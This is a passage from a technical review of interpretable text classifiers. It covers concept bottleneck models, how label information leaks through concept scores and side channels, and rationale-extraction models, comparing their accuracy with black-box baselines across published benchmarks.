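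| Emotions, 28 labels | RoBERTa | macro F1 | 52.30 | 45.87 | +6.43 |
| Missing verb, whole vocabulary | Qwen | accuracy | 52.71 | 50.77 | +1.94 |
| Missing verb, whole vocabulary | Qwen | right word in top ten | 86.76 | 80.88 | +5.88 |

The losses tend to be larger when the model has to choose among more answers, although the measures differ too much for an exact comparison. On the missing-verb task, the bottleneck did slightly better than the black box on auxiliaries such as "is" and "have", but scored 4.5 points lower on ordinary verbs, which are far more varied.

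The loss on emotions falls mainly on rare labels, which weigh heavily in macro F1. Pooling all the decisions before computing F1 shrinks the gap from 6.4 points to 3.3.

The penalties that keep the concepts sparse and distinct don't seem to be responsible for the gap. When Ranjbar and colleagues trained the same modules without them, macro F1 was 45.11, no better than with them. Starting from a better backbone helped much more. When they fine-tuned RoBERTa in the ordinary way, froze it, and then trained the concept modules, macro F1 rose to 50.90, 1.4 points below the black box. On AG News the same procedure gave 95.08%, a quarter of a point above the black box.

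A concept layer of this kind can therefore preserve most of RoBERTa's accuracy on emotions. The model that learned everything at once could also adjust its backbone, but training found a worse solution. So most of its 6.4-point loss seems to come from the difficulty of training the backbone through the concept layer. Fine-tuning the backbone first can avoid this difficulty.

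## Whether the accuracy passes through the named concepts

The accuracy gaps so far measure only differences in final predictions, and two bottlenecks with the same gap can reach their predictions in different ways. One may predict the star rating from the quality of the food, while another encodes the rating in the decimals of its food score. The second model's accuracy is no evidence that readable models can be accurate. Researchers have developed several ways to distinguish such models, mostly for image classifiers, and have found that many bottlenecks match a black box only by using information that their concepts don't name.

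### How a food score can contain the star rating

Suppose two reviews both praise the food and agree on every other concept, but one gives four stars and the other five. If the bottleneck scores food at 0.60 for both, its final classifier can only guess between the two ratings. Training can solve this by moving the score to 0.58 for the four-star review and 0.62 for the five-star one. A reader would take either number to mean "probably good food". The classifier can still separate them if it learns a large weight, for instance

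five-star score − four-star score = 100 × (food − 0.60).

The difference is −2 for the four-star review and +2 for the five-star review, so the classifier gives the correct rating a probability of 88% each time.

This trick lowers the average rating penalty from 0.69 to 0.13 and raises the average concept penalty only from 0.5108 to 0.5114, so joint training rewards it. Both scores still round to "positive", so concept accuracy doesn't change. High concept accuracy therefore can't rule out leakage.

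The excess information can be measured in bits. If four and five stars are equally common among these reviews, the label "food: positive" reveals nothing about which of the two ratings a review has, while the exact score reveals one bit. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes this concepts-task leakage from interconcept leakage, in which one concept's score reveals more about another concept than the first concept's true value does. If the food score rises slightly whenever the service was good, correcting the service score by hand leaves some of the old service information in the food score.

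A side channel carries information alongside the concept scores rather than hidden inside them. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) still counts this as leakage. Some side channels are easy to overlook. In a concept embedding model, for example, each concept has a list of numbers as well as a score, and the final classifier takes the lists as input. A user who sees only the scores sees a small part of what the classifier uses.

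### Rounding the scores

If the information is in the decimals, rounding every score to 0 or 1 should remove it. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) recounts an early demonstration by Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) that used handwritten digits. The task was to classify each digit as odd or even, and the bottleneck had concepts for only two of the digits. Those concepts don't indicate whether a 7 is odd, yet the model did much better than chance. With rounded scores, uninformative concepts gave an accuracy near 50%, the same as guessing. The 2022 paper explains the leak by noting that unrounded concept scores are a projection of the image data, and a projection preserves some of the data's structure whatever the concepts are called.

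Havasi and colleagues (2022) made rounding part of the model. Their hard bottleneck passes only yes-or-no values to the final classifier. An extended version predicts the concepts one at a time, so each can depend on the earlier ones.

Rounding doesn't prevent all leakage. Eight yes-or-no values have 256 possible patterns, enough to give each of 200 classes a different one. A model could mark "quiet room" as true for every five-star review, whether or not the customer mentions noise. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) therefore tests models by removing the concepts that contribute most to the prediction. Accuracy should fall sharply if the prediction depends on those concepts. In a dummy model with purely random "concepts", accuracy fell only slowly, because the information was spread over all of them.

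### Measuring the extra information

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed both kinds of leakage for four designs, each trained once on image concepts. A leakage of zero would mean that the predicted concepts reveal no more than the true ones.

| Design | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
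| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The energy-based model appears to leak the least, but only because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. A low leakage score is a good sign only if the model has to use its concepts to predict the label.

Mutual information is also hard to estimate for continuous scores. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026) compare two linear classifiers instead. They sort the concepts by how strongly the true values correlate with the label, weakest first. They then train one classifier on the true values of the first few concepts and the other on the predicted values of the same concepts, and compare F1. True values that barely correlate with the label should predict it poorly, so if the predicted values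 do much better, they must contain other information about the label. The comparison doesn't depend on the model's own final layer, but it requires true concept labels.

Debole and colleagues studied image bottlenecks whose concept labels came from vision-language models, which match pictures to text. These bottlenecks often predicted the right class from poor concepts, and overall their task accuracy was not strongly related to concept quality.

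### Meaningless concepts as a control

A model that depends on its concepts should fail when they are nonsense. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts for ImageNet100, a task with 100 kinds of object, with random strings such as "yeoxs" and, in another test, with Roman law terms. Linear bottlenecks still reached more than 85% accuracy, compared with 91.3% for a linear classifier on the same backbone without a bottleneck.

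This is possible because a linear bottleneck with enough units can match any linear classifier on the same backbone. Changing the names changes the directions along which the concept layer measures the image, but with enough directions the final layer can still reconstruct the information required for classification.

Tapli and colleagues inserted a non-linear step into the part of the model that computes the concepts. Replacing the concepts with random strings then lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points, from 85.5% to about 60%. Guessing would give 1%, so much of the accuracy still doesn't depend on what the concepts mean. This supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that the step forces predictions to pass through the concepts. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) arranges concepts in a hierarchy, so that each decision can use only a few of them, and it also reached 75% with random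 concepts.

*VLG-CBM* (2024) points to evidence that randomly selected concepts approach the accuracy of carefully chosen ones as their number grows. It therefore introduces a measure of how many concepts a model uses for a prediction, called the number of effective concepts, and proposes comparing models at the same value. An explanation with five concepts is also easier to read than one with 200.

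Using only a few concepts does not guarantee that a model avoids leakage, however. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) added irrelevant concepts with artificial leakage to the real ones. With five effective concepts, a linear bottleneck selected between 12% and 78% of the irrelevant concepts, depending on which of five image data sets was used. A model limited to a few concepts has to choose among them, and it may choose a leaky one because leaky concepts predict the label well. Debole and colleagues also object that sparsity depends on how the final layer was trained, which is unrelated to leakage.

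### Correcting concepts by hand

If a person replaces a wrong concept score with the right one, the prediction should improve. The ability to make such corrections is one of the main reasons for building a bottleneck, but leakage can stop them from helping. In the restaurant example, replacing a food score of 0.62 with a standard value for "positive" erases the hidden rating, so the correction can make the prediction worse. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that the error of ordinary image bottlenecks sometimes rose as they corrected more concepts.

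But a model can respond well to corrections and still leak heavily. Espinosa Zarlenga gave a bird classifier only 22 named concepts and a side channel of 500 unnamed numbers. The classifier reached 73.3% accuracy, while a strict bottleneck with the same concepts reached 47.6%. In ordinary training, corrections had almost no effect on a model with a side channel of this size. When Espinosa Zarlenga added a loss that penalises wrong predictions made with all the concepts set to their true values, the model responded to corrections and kept its accuracy.

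It also used the concepts much as the strict model did. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights in the two final layers. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, close to the 4.5 that matched between two training runs of the strict model. Without the added loss, 2.0 matched.

Espinosa Zarlenga uses this evidence to defend some leakage as "benign". Lists of concepts are almost always incomplete, so a model without leakage has to give up accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga would rather let the missing information in and keep it separate from the part of each concept that a person can correct. The model then only partly explains its prediction, but a strict bottleneck with the same concepts would explain no more.

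In *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra consider response to corrections too weak a test, because a model can rely heavily on both its concepts and its side channel. Espinosa Zarlenga's bird classifier is an example. Its 26-point lead over the strict model must come from the 500 unnamed numbers, and a user can't tell from the 22 concept scores which birds it would have got wrong without those numbers. Such a model may well be more useful than the strict one, but its accuracy doesn't show how accurate a model can be when it has to predict from readable concepts.

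### The audit of the bird images

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough investigation of a single data set. CUB, the standard test for image concept bottlenecks, has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. For each photo, one online worker recorded attributes such as a curved beak or a red wing.

Saralajew and colleagues first trained three kinds of model to name the species from the recorded attributes alone, without the photo. The best was right 37.5% of the time, while the reported accuracy of widely used bottlenecks is above 70%. An image model could exceed 37.5% using the same concepts, because the workers made mistakes and the model can pick up shades between yes and no. Still, the recorded concepts alone can't explain the usual results.

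The training labels are part of the explanation. Most researchers take a majority vote within each species and give all its photos the same concepts, even photos where the wing is out of sight. These labels match the labels for individual photos only about 82% of the time. A model can score 100% on the majority-vote labels by recognising the species and outputting the concepts assigned to it.

To test whether predictions bypass the concepts, Saralajew and colleagues trained a new linear classifier on each finished model's concept scores, and another on the rounded scores. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

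| Concept labels | Model | Own accuracy | From exact scores | From rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For each photo | Concept bottleneck | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 |
| | Concept embedding model | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 |
| For each species | Concept bottleneck | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 |
| | Concept embedding model | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 |

With labels for each photo, the concept embedding model is 15 points more accurate than the best result the new classifier got from the model's scores. A classifier trained on the embeddings reached 68.6%, so the embeddings contained the information missing from the scores. The bottleneck's smaller differences may only reflect differences in how the two classifiers learned.

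Rounding the concept scores to yes or no lowers accuracy by five points or more when the concepts are labeled for each photo, but hardly at all when they are labeled for each species. In the second case, every species has its own pattern of yes and no, and the pattern identifies the bird. A researcher who tested only for a loss of accuracy from rounding would wrongly conclude that these models don't leak.

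The next experiment tested how species information gets into the concept scores. Each score came from an image patch of limited size, so the score for a wing could not use information from the whole bird. The concept labels were assigned by species, and species accuracy was again measured with a linear classifier on the concept scores.

| What each concept score can use | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
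|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the photo | 95.8 | 72.1 |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4 | 42.8 |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0 | 32.0 |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2 | 15.9 |

With patches of 33 pixels, species accuracy fell close to what the recorded attributes support. Some of the lost information is legitimate, since a small patch can also miss the shape of a wing. The restricted backbone may also differ from the ordinary one in other ways. Joint training had a clearer effect. With the same patches, it raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%.

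Finally, the researchers blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to. In the concept embedding model, the concept's score fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the blurring changed the predicted species in 19% of cases. Small patches didn't fully solve this problem. When the model learned from labels for each species, it often based its scores for body, wing and tail on the head, which best identifies the species.

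### A penalty for saying too much

Almudévar and colleagues attribute leakage to how bottlenecks are trained. Each activation must contain enough information to predict its concept, but it can also contain other information. Even an activation that encoded the entire photo would meet this requirement, so in their view the usual design has no real bottleneck.

Their minimal concept bottleneck adds the missing requirement. It tries to predict each activation from the true concept alone, and penalises whatever the concept can't predict. For yes-or-no concepts, the penalty comes down to a squared distance from a fixed target:

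penalty = (activation − 3)² if the concept is present, (activation + 3)² if it is absent.

Training also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the activations. In the restaurant example, food scores of 0.58 and 0.62 correspond to activations of 0.32 and 0.49 before the sigmoid function. The penalty pulls both towards 3, and the noise obscures the difference of 0.17 between them.

Almudévar and colleagues tested this on five image data sets, from which they withheld some useful concepts. They measured leakage as the share of uncertainty about the withheld attributes that can be resolved from the model's activations but not from the named concepts alone. All figures are percentages. The hard bottleneck is the version that predicts one concept at a time, and the minimal bottleneck is the one with the strongest penalty they tried.

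| Data | Black box | Ordinary bottleneck | Hard bottleneck | Minimal bottleneck | Leakage: ordinary | Leakage: minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 100.0 | 99.9 | 24.2 | 24.9 | 28.1 | 0.0 |
| Shapes3D | 100.0 | 100.0 | 29.7 | 30.1 | 18.1 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.1 | 73.8 | 68.9 | 70.5 | 18.5 | 17.6 |
| CUB | 77.4 | 77.6 | 75.5 | 73.5 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| AwA2 (animals) | 91.6 | 91.1 | 89.9 | 88.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

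In MPI3D and Shapes3D, the model has to name an object's shape from concepts such as its colour and size, which carry little information about shape. The ordinary bottleneck still matches the black box's accuracy. Once it can no longer leak information beyond the named concepts, the accuracy gap on MPI3D grows from 0.1 to 75 points.

The other data sets have more informative concepts, and there the strongest penalty lowers accuracy by 2.4 to 4.1 points compared with the ordinary bottleneck. On CIFAR-10 it hardly reduces leakage, so removing the leakage fully could lower accuracy by much more than 3.3 points. A medium penalty on CUB lowers accuracy by just 0.2 points, but it reduces leakage only from 3.8% to 2.8%, a change no larger than the spread between runs. Almudévar and colleagues argue that this kind of loss is not a defect, because the lost accuracy never came from the concepts.

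### Side channels without a loss of accuracy

Several results suggest that a model can limit its dependence on its side channel with almost no loss of accuracy. Debot and Marra measure this dependence with the Sidechannel Independence Score, the share of inputs for which the prediction stays the same when values unrelated to the input replace those in the side channel. (They state that a score of 60% on 1,000 images has a 95% range of 58% to 62%, but the inequality they use gives roughly 56% to 64%.) During training, they penalize every difference between the predictions with and without the side channel.

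A linear model that judged whether celebrities in photographs were young reached 84.94% accuracy without the penalty and 84.75% with it. With the penalty, the largest weights moved from unnamed numbers to concepts such as grey hair. Here the concepts could evidently replace most of what the side channel had supplied.

This isn't always possible, even when the concepts are complete. In another task the model adds two handwritten digits, and the concepts identify both digits. A linear final layer can't compute the answer from them, much as it can't compute "A or B, but not both". When models with a linear final layer are trained without a penalty, the side channel supplies the missing combinations. Debot and Marra found that these models were either accurate and fully dependent on the side channel, or independent of it and very inaccurate. Models with a neural network as the final layer could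 be accurate without the side channel, though a network is harder to read than a list of weights. Simplifying the final layer can therefore push information into the side channel, which nobody can read.

Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Concept-Residual Models*, keep the side channel but train it not to repeat what the concepts contain. They report that this restored the model's reliance on its concepts "without sacrificing predictive performance" on five image data sets. The result is plausible because the side channel may still supply everything the concepts lack, but for the same reason it doesn't show that the concepts are sufficient. As Debot and Marra point out, removing the overlap doesn't otherwise reduce how much a model uses its side channel.

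### What this implies for text

All these experiments used images, and Debot and Marra leave language for future work. Applying the results to text therefore relies mostly on inference, though the designs have much in common.

Tan and colleagues trained their restaurant-review bottleneck jointly and passed exact scores to the final classifier, the combination that makes leakage easiest. Correcting the model's concepts raised its accuracy, but the same was true of Espinosa Zarlenga's bird classifier, which got much of its accuracy from something other than its named concepts. Independent training, in which the final classifier doesn't learn from fractional scores, was less accurate on the reviews, so some of joint training's advantage may be leakage. However, the two models may not be directly comparable, because joint training made the review model's concepts more accurate rather than less.

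The first step of the CUB audit would be easy to repeat on these reviews. Four aspects with three possible labels each allow only 81 combinations, and a classifier trained on the human labels alone would show how well they predict the stars. If its accuracy were about 71%, leakage would not be needed to explain the accuracy of RoBERTa's bottleneck. If it were 60%, about 11 points would have to come from something other than the labels, such as how warmly the customer praises the food. This extra information could be a legitimate degree of the concept or a hidden star rating, and rounding the concept scores would not distinguish the two.

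CB-LLM resembles the bird models trained on labels for each species, because its corrected training scores identify the class. The audit suggests that the score for "Rude staff" could therefore respond to any sign of a negative review, as the scores for wings responded to the bird's head. One could test this by deleting the sentence about the staff from a review and checking whether the score falls. Sun and colleagues instead removed a whole concept from the model, which tests whether the model uses the score but not what the score measures.

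An even harder test of CB-LLM would replace its concepts with random strings, half assigned to positive reviews and half to negative ones. After the correction, the strings' scores would still reveal the class of every training review, so the model would probably classify almost as well as before. If so, its small accuracy gap would be little evidence that meaningful concepts are enough for the task. The larger gap without the correction, almost four points for RoBERTa, would be a better estimate of the accuracy lost by relying on meaningful concepts, although the uncorrected scores can also leak information about the class.

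Text models also have side channels. CT-CBM eventually removes its side channel, so its final accuracy doesn't depend on one. The text generator of Sun and colleagues keeps its side channel and uses adversarial training similar to the method of Zabounidis and colleagues. This training has the same limit, because most of the information needed to choose the next word still has to come through the unlabelled side channel.

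A text bottleneck can also avoid some of these problems by design. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, built one that detects fraudulent emails from six concepts, including time pressure and a request to reply. A separate classifier detects each concept, and the final classifier was trained independently of them. The model correctly classified 92.3% of test emails. The researchers built it to study how people work with such a system and did not compare it with a black box, so its accuracy gap is unknown. But with only six concepts and no joint training, it has far fewer ways for information about the answer to leak through the concepts than a jointly trained model with exact scores.

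## Classifiers that see only an extracted part of the text

A rationale model predicts a label from an extract of the text rather than from concept scores. One network, the selector, reads the whole text and picks out some of its words or sentences. A second network, the predictor, receives only this extract, called the rationale, and predicts the label from it. If the rationale for a 200-word restaurant review is "cold soup, rude waiter", the reader knows that the predictor received only those four words. The predictor has less information than an ordinary classifier, so it may be less accurate. In the published comparisons, the loss in accuracy ranges from almost nothing to more than 20 points.

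### Learning to select words from labels alone

The design comes from Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, who trained both networks together without telling the selector which words matter. It learns from the ordinary labels and from two penalties, one for length and one for scattered selection:

cost = prediction loss + λ₁ · (words selected) + λ₂ · (switches).

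A switch is any point where a selected word stands next to an unselected one. Suppose the penalty is λ₁ = 0.1 per selected word plus λ₂ = 0.2 per switch, and the sentence is "the food was cold and the waiter ignored us all evening". Selecting "waiter ignored us" has a penalty of 0.7, for three words and two switches. Selecting "food", "cold" and "ignored" has a penalty of 1.5, because the three words create six switches. The model will select the scattered words only if their prediction loss is more than 0.8 below that of the phrase.

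Selection is hard to learn because neural networks learn by making small changes that lower the loss, and there is no small change between including a word and leaving it out. Trying every selection is also impossible, since a 145-word beer review, the average length in Lei and colleagues' data, has about 4 × 10⁴³ of them. The selector also needs a good predictor to learn which words are useful, and the predictor needs good selections to learn from. Dai and Goebel (2026) call this a "chicken and egg" problem in *Learn from A Rationalist*.

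Lei and colleagues solved the first difficulty by sampling. The selector gives each word a probability, draws a few selections at random, and computes the cost of each. If p(z) is the probability of selection z and θ stands for the selector's parameters, the gradient of the expected cost is

average over samples of [cost(z) · ∂ log p(z)/∂θ].

Training therefore makes selections with a high loss less likely relative to those with a low loss. But the loss is a single number for the whole selection, so it doesn't show which of the selected words helped, and the estimate is very noisy.

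A continuous relaxation replaces the yes-or-no choice with a number that can vary smoothly. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, draw a number between −0.1 and 1.1 for each word, then set anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. Many words get exactly 0 or 1, and the numbers in between provide a usable gradient. Researchers can also set the share of words to keep in advance, whereas Lei and colleagues had to find it by trying different penalties.

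The simplest solution is to train the selector and predictor separately. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) do this in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* with a method called FRESH. They fine-tune a BERT-type model on the full texts and use its attention weights or gradients to score each word. They then extract either the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring unbroken span, and train a new model on these extracts alone. The scores don't need to explain the first model correctly, because the new model sees only the extract.

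### Small losses with recurrent networks

On beer reviews, Lei and colleagues' full-text network predicted ratings with a mean squared error of 0.0087 on a scale from 0 to 1, or a typical error of about half a star. Their rationale model was nearly as accurate using only a few words from each review. A version trained on appearance ratings kept 14% of the words, and 96% of these were in sentences that people had marked as about appearance. Appearance ratings suit a rationale model well because a phrase like "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" contains nearly all the information needed to predict the rating.

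Selection can even help when most of the text is irrelevant. In a second experiment, the network had to find similar questions on a forum for users of the Ubuntu operating system. It was scored by mean average precision, which is higher when the similar questions are ranked nearer the top. It scored 53.0 with the body of each question, 54.6 with a rationale of about 12% of the words, and 60.0 with the title alone. The rationale model's lead over the full body may be partly due to the title, since the model could apparently select words from there too.

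Bastings and colleagues tested a harder task, sorting sentences from film reviews into five grades from very negative to very positive. Their model reached 45.8% accuracy with about 40% of the words, compared with 47.4% for an LSTM given the whole sentence. The standard test set has 2,210 sentences, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.1 points, and the 1.6-point gap is only weak evidence of a loss. Their sampling-based model lost 5.2 points, which suggests that the difficulty of training can reduce accuracy more than the missing words do.

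### What BERT loses when it reads an extract

Jain and colleagues compared full-text and rationale models on five data sets, using the same BERT-type backbones for both. In one of them, Evidence Inference, the model reads the abstract of a clinical trial and decides whether a treatment raised, lowered or didn't change some outcome. In another, MultiRC, it judges whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is true. The table gives macro F1 scores in percent and gaps in F1 points. "Joint" is the better of two BERT versions of Lei and colleagues' method.

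| Data | Average length | Share kept | Words kept | Full text | Joint | FRESH | Gap: FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 17 | 20% | 3 | 90 | 74 | 81 | +9 |
| AG News | 30 | 20% | 6 | 94 | 92 | 91 | +3 |
| Evidence Inference | 349 | 10% | 35 | 73 | 53 | 68 | +5 |
| MultiRC | 297 | 20% | 59 | 68 | 64 | 67 | +1 |
| Whole film reviews | 728 | 30% | 218 | 95 | 87 | 94 | +1 |

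The losses are probably slightly larger than they look, because the FRESH column shows the best of four versions on each test set.

The number of words kept explains the losses better than the subject matter does, since both the largest and the smallest loss occur on film reviews. A whole review repeats its verdict many times, so 218 words are plenty to convey it. Keeping 20% of a 17-word sentence leaves three words, and dropping a "not" or a "but" can reverse the meaning. Evidence Inference is an exception, losing five points with 35 words kept. The difficulty there is finding the one or two sentences that report the right outcome for the right treatment.

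Joint training was still unreliable with BERT. On the film-review sentences, the joint model's F1 ranged from 47 to 84 across five random seeds, while FRESH with attention scores stayed between 80 and 82. Jain and colleagues also tested a version of Bastings and colleagues' model, which scored between 18 and 80 on AG News. Both joint methods tended to select either everything or nothing, so Jain and colleagues cut their selections to the required length at test time. This may have hurt both methods, because their predictors had not been trained on extracts of that length.

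In a controlled study, *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020) extracted whole sentences as rationales instead of words. The selector gives each sentence a probability of being selected, and training penalises the distance between this probability and a target share, such as 20%, to stop the selector from dropping too much. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, an ordinary length penalty shrank the rationales to 4% of the sentences when the target was 20%, while the new penalty kept them at 22%.

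All the models in the next table use BERT-base, and the scores are weighted F1 in percent, averaged over five seeds. The task in FEVER is to decide whether a source text supports or refutes a claim.

| Data | Sentences kept | Full text | Rationale | Gap | With some human rationales | Gap | Sentences chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 20% | 89.5 | 84.7 | +4.8 | 88.8 | +0.7 | 91.8 |
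| MultiRC | 25% | 66.8 | 62.1 | +4.7 | 66.4 | +0.4 | 76.6 |
| Whole film reviews | 40% | 91.0 | 84.0 | +7.0 | 85.4 | +5.6 | 97.0 |
| BoolQ | 20% | 65.6 | 65.2 | +0.4 | 63.4 | +2.2 | 85.9 |
| Evidence Inference | 20% | 52.1 | 46.3 | +5.8 | 46.7 | +5.4 | 71.7 |

The rationale model lost between 4.7 and 7.0 points on four of the five tasks. It lost only 0.4 points on BoolQ, but the full-text model there scored 20 points less than a model that received only the sentences people had chosen. The full-text model evidently made little use of the evidence in the passage, so extracting part of the text could not lower accuracy much. On BoolQ and Evidence Inference, the "full text" was itself one passage that a word-matching program had picked from a longer document. For Evidence Inference, only 52% of these passages contained the evidence people had marked.

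When a quarter of the training examples came with human rationales, the loss in accuracy nearly vanished on FEVER and MultiRC. Paranjape and colleagues conclude that a little supervision can help build interpretable models "without compromising task performance", but their results on films and Evidence Inference don't support this. As with concept labels, the comparison is also uneven, because only the extracting model was trained on the human rationales. A matched full-text model would learn to mark the same sentences as a side task while still predicting from the whole text.

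On FEVER, the F1 score rose as Paranjape and colleagues let the model keep more sentences. In principle, a higher limit can never reduce accuracy, because the predictor can ignore words it doesn't need. A rationale model with a high enough limit is a full-text model, so a reported loss of accuracy means little unless the paper also gives the share of text kept.

### The same reviews with different methods

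*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark of seven data sets in which people have marked the evidence for each label. The paper tests a pipeline of two BERT models, one trained on the human marks to select evidence and the other trained to predict the label from that evidence. On full-length film reviews, the pipeline scored 86.0, against 97.0 for a model that read the full text. Another model, whose selector could pick single words and was trained jointly with the predictor, scored 92.0 without using the human marks.

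Published losses on these film reviews range from 1 point with FRESH to 11 with the pipeline. The loss seems to depend on whether the model selects words or sentences. When Paranjape and colleagues let their model select words instead of sentences, and put an LSTM on top of BERT, its score rose from 84.0 to 93.5. Some of this gain may come from the LSTM, which lets the model read past BERT's limit of 512 tokens. The test set has only 200 reviews, so one point is two reviews, and the smallest losses could be due to chance.

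Two ERASER results show how comparing models with different backbones can exaggerate the benefit of selecting evidence. On full-length articles from Evidence Inference, the pipeline scored 70.8 F1 and the full-text model 42.9. The articles were too long for BERT, so DeYoung and colleagues gave the full-text model an LSTM with older word vectors, and only the pipeline learned from evidence that people had marked. The pipeline's 7-point lead on BoolQ has the same two explanations.

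Where the models did share a backbone, the pipeline's largest loss was on e-SNLI, where the task is to classify whether the second of two short sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The full-text model scored 96.0 and the pipeline 73.3. The two sentences differ in only a few places, but identifying which differences matter usually requires comparing most of their words. A jointly trained selector scored 91.7, possibly in part because of how people marked this data set.

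### When the choice of words gives away the label

The selector reads the whole text, so it can work out the label itself and convey it through its choice of extract. Suppose a review contains nine opinions, each of which independently has a 70% chance of matching the overall verdict. A classifier that reads one opinion at random is right 70% of the time, and one that goes with the majority of all nine is right 90% of the time. If the selector counts all nine and passes on one opinion from the majority side, the predictor also reaches 90% accuracy, with a ninth of the text. An extract such as "delicious" accurately shows what the predictor saw, but it doesn't show that the selector made the decision, or that the review also contained four complaints.

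In the extreme case, the selected words can be meaningless. The selector could pick a comma for every positive review and a full stop for every negative one, and joint training would teach the predictor this code. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) lists this among the known failures of rationale models, as a case in which the predictor does no significant reasoning of its own. The relaxation of Bastings and colleagues allows a subtler code. At test time, a word can still have a value such as 0.6, which scales the numbers that represent it, so the exact fraction could carry information, as the decimals of a concept score can.

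The pattern of words that people mark can also give away the label. In e-SNLI, annotators had to mark at least one word of the first sentence if the second followed from it, and at least one word of each sentence if the two contradicted each other. If neither was true, they were allowed to mark words only in the second sentence. A selector that imitated these marks perfectly would therefore select nothing from the first sentence of every "neither" pair, and the predictor could recognise the class from that alone. The joint model scored 91.7 when it learned from the marks and 90.3 when it didn't, so any advantage from this pattern was small.

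The same problem affects the last column of Paranjape and colleagues' results. The people who chose the sentences marked evidence for the correct label. In a negative review they would choose the complaints and leave out the praise, which makes the label easier to predict. The score of 97.0 on film reviews is therefore not a fair estimate of the accuracy possible with a selector that isn't given the label.

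One way to detect a code is to look at the words that the selector left behind. A good rationale should be sufficient, meaning that it leads to the same prediction as the full text, and comprehensive, meaning that the remaining text doesn't reveal the label, as *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) puts it. DeYoung and colleagues turn both into numbers. If m(x) is the probability a model gives its predicted class when it reads text x, and r is the rationale, then

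comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r),
sufficiency = m(x) − m(r).

A high comprehensiveness score and a low sufficiency score are good. Removing only the commas from a glowing review would hardly change m, so a comma code would have a comprehensiveness score near zero. But DeYoung and colleagues report these scores only for models that read the full text. They consider models that select words faithful by construction, and check only whether their rationales agree with human marks.

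People can also replace the predictor, since they don't know the code. Jain and colleagues showed annotators extracts from 100 test examples of each task. The table gives the share they classified correctly from unbroken spans.

| Extract | Whole film reviews | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by people | 99% | 87% |
| Chosen by FRESH | 92% | 69% |
| Random, same length | 84% | 65% |

People classified FRESH's extracts about as well as its predictor did, so the predictor doesn't seem to rely on a code that people can't read. A random third of a film review is enough for 84% accuracy, which helps explain why shortening reviews lowers accuracy so little. On MultiRC, FRESH lost only one F1 point even though its extracts were hardly better than random ones, so the small loss doesn't mean that it found the evidence. The full-text model probably missed much of the evidence too.

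Several designs try to stop the selector and predictor from developing a code during training. One adds a third network that predicts the label from the unselected words, and penalises the selector when this network succeeds, for example because the selector passed on commas and left "delicious" behind. Another makes the selector and predictor share an encoder, so that both respond to similar features of the text. A third produces a separate rationale for each class. Brinner and Zarrieß describe the first and third as only partial solutions. Training the selector and predictor separately, as in FRESH, removes the reward for inventing a code, but the predictor can still learn from any accidental link between the label and the kind of words selected.

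Brinner and Zarrieß avoid the problem with a model that classifies the full text and, in the same pass, marks the words that matter for each class. The model is trained to mark words that would be enough for its own prediction, but it is never trained to classify from the marked words alone. Brinner and Zarrieß therefore expect no loss of accuracy. However, changing the marks wouldn't change the prediction, so the marks fail the causal test for interpretability by design. The model's accuracy also doesn't show how well a classifier can do with only part of the text.

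### CLARITY and larger backbones

*Connecting Concept Layers and Rationales to Enhance Language Model Interpretability* (Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) combines rationales with a concept bottleneck. Its model, CLARITY, selects words, converts them into concept scores, and predicts the label from those scores. CLARITY comes closer to black-box accuracy than any of the rationale models above. The table shows accuracy in percent and gaps in percentage points.

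| Backbone | Data | Black box | CLARITY | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | AG News | 91.0 | 90.8 | +0.2 |
| | DBpedia | 99.4 | 99.4 | 0.0 |
| | CEBaB | 78.9 | 79.1 | −0.2 |
| | Yelp | 96.2 | 96.2 | 0.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | AG News | 92.3 | 92.3 | 0.0 |
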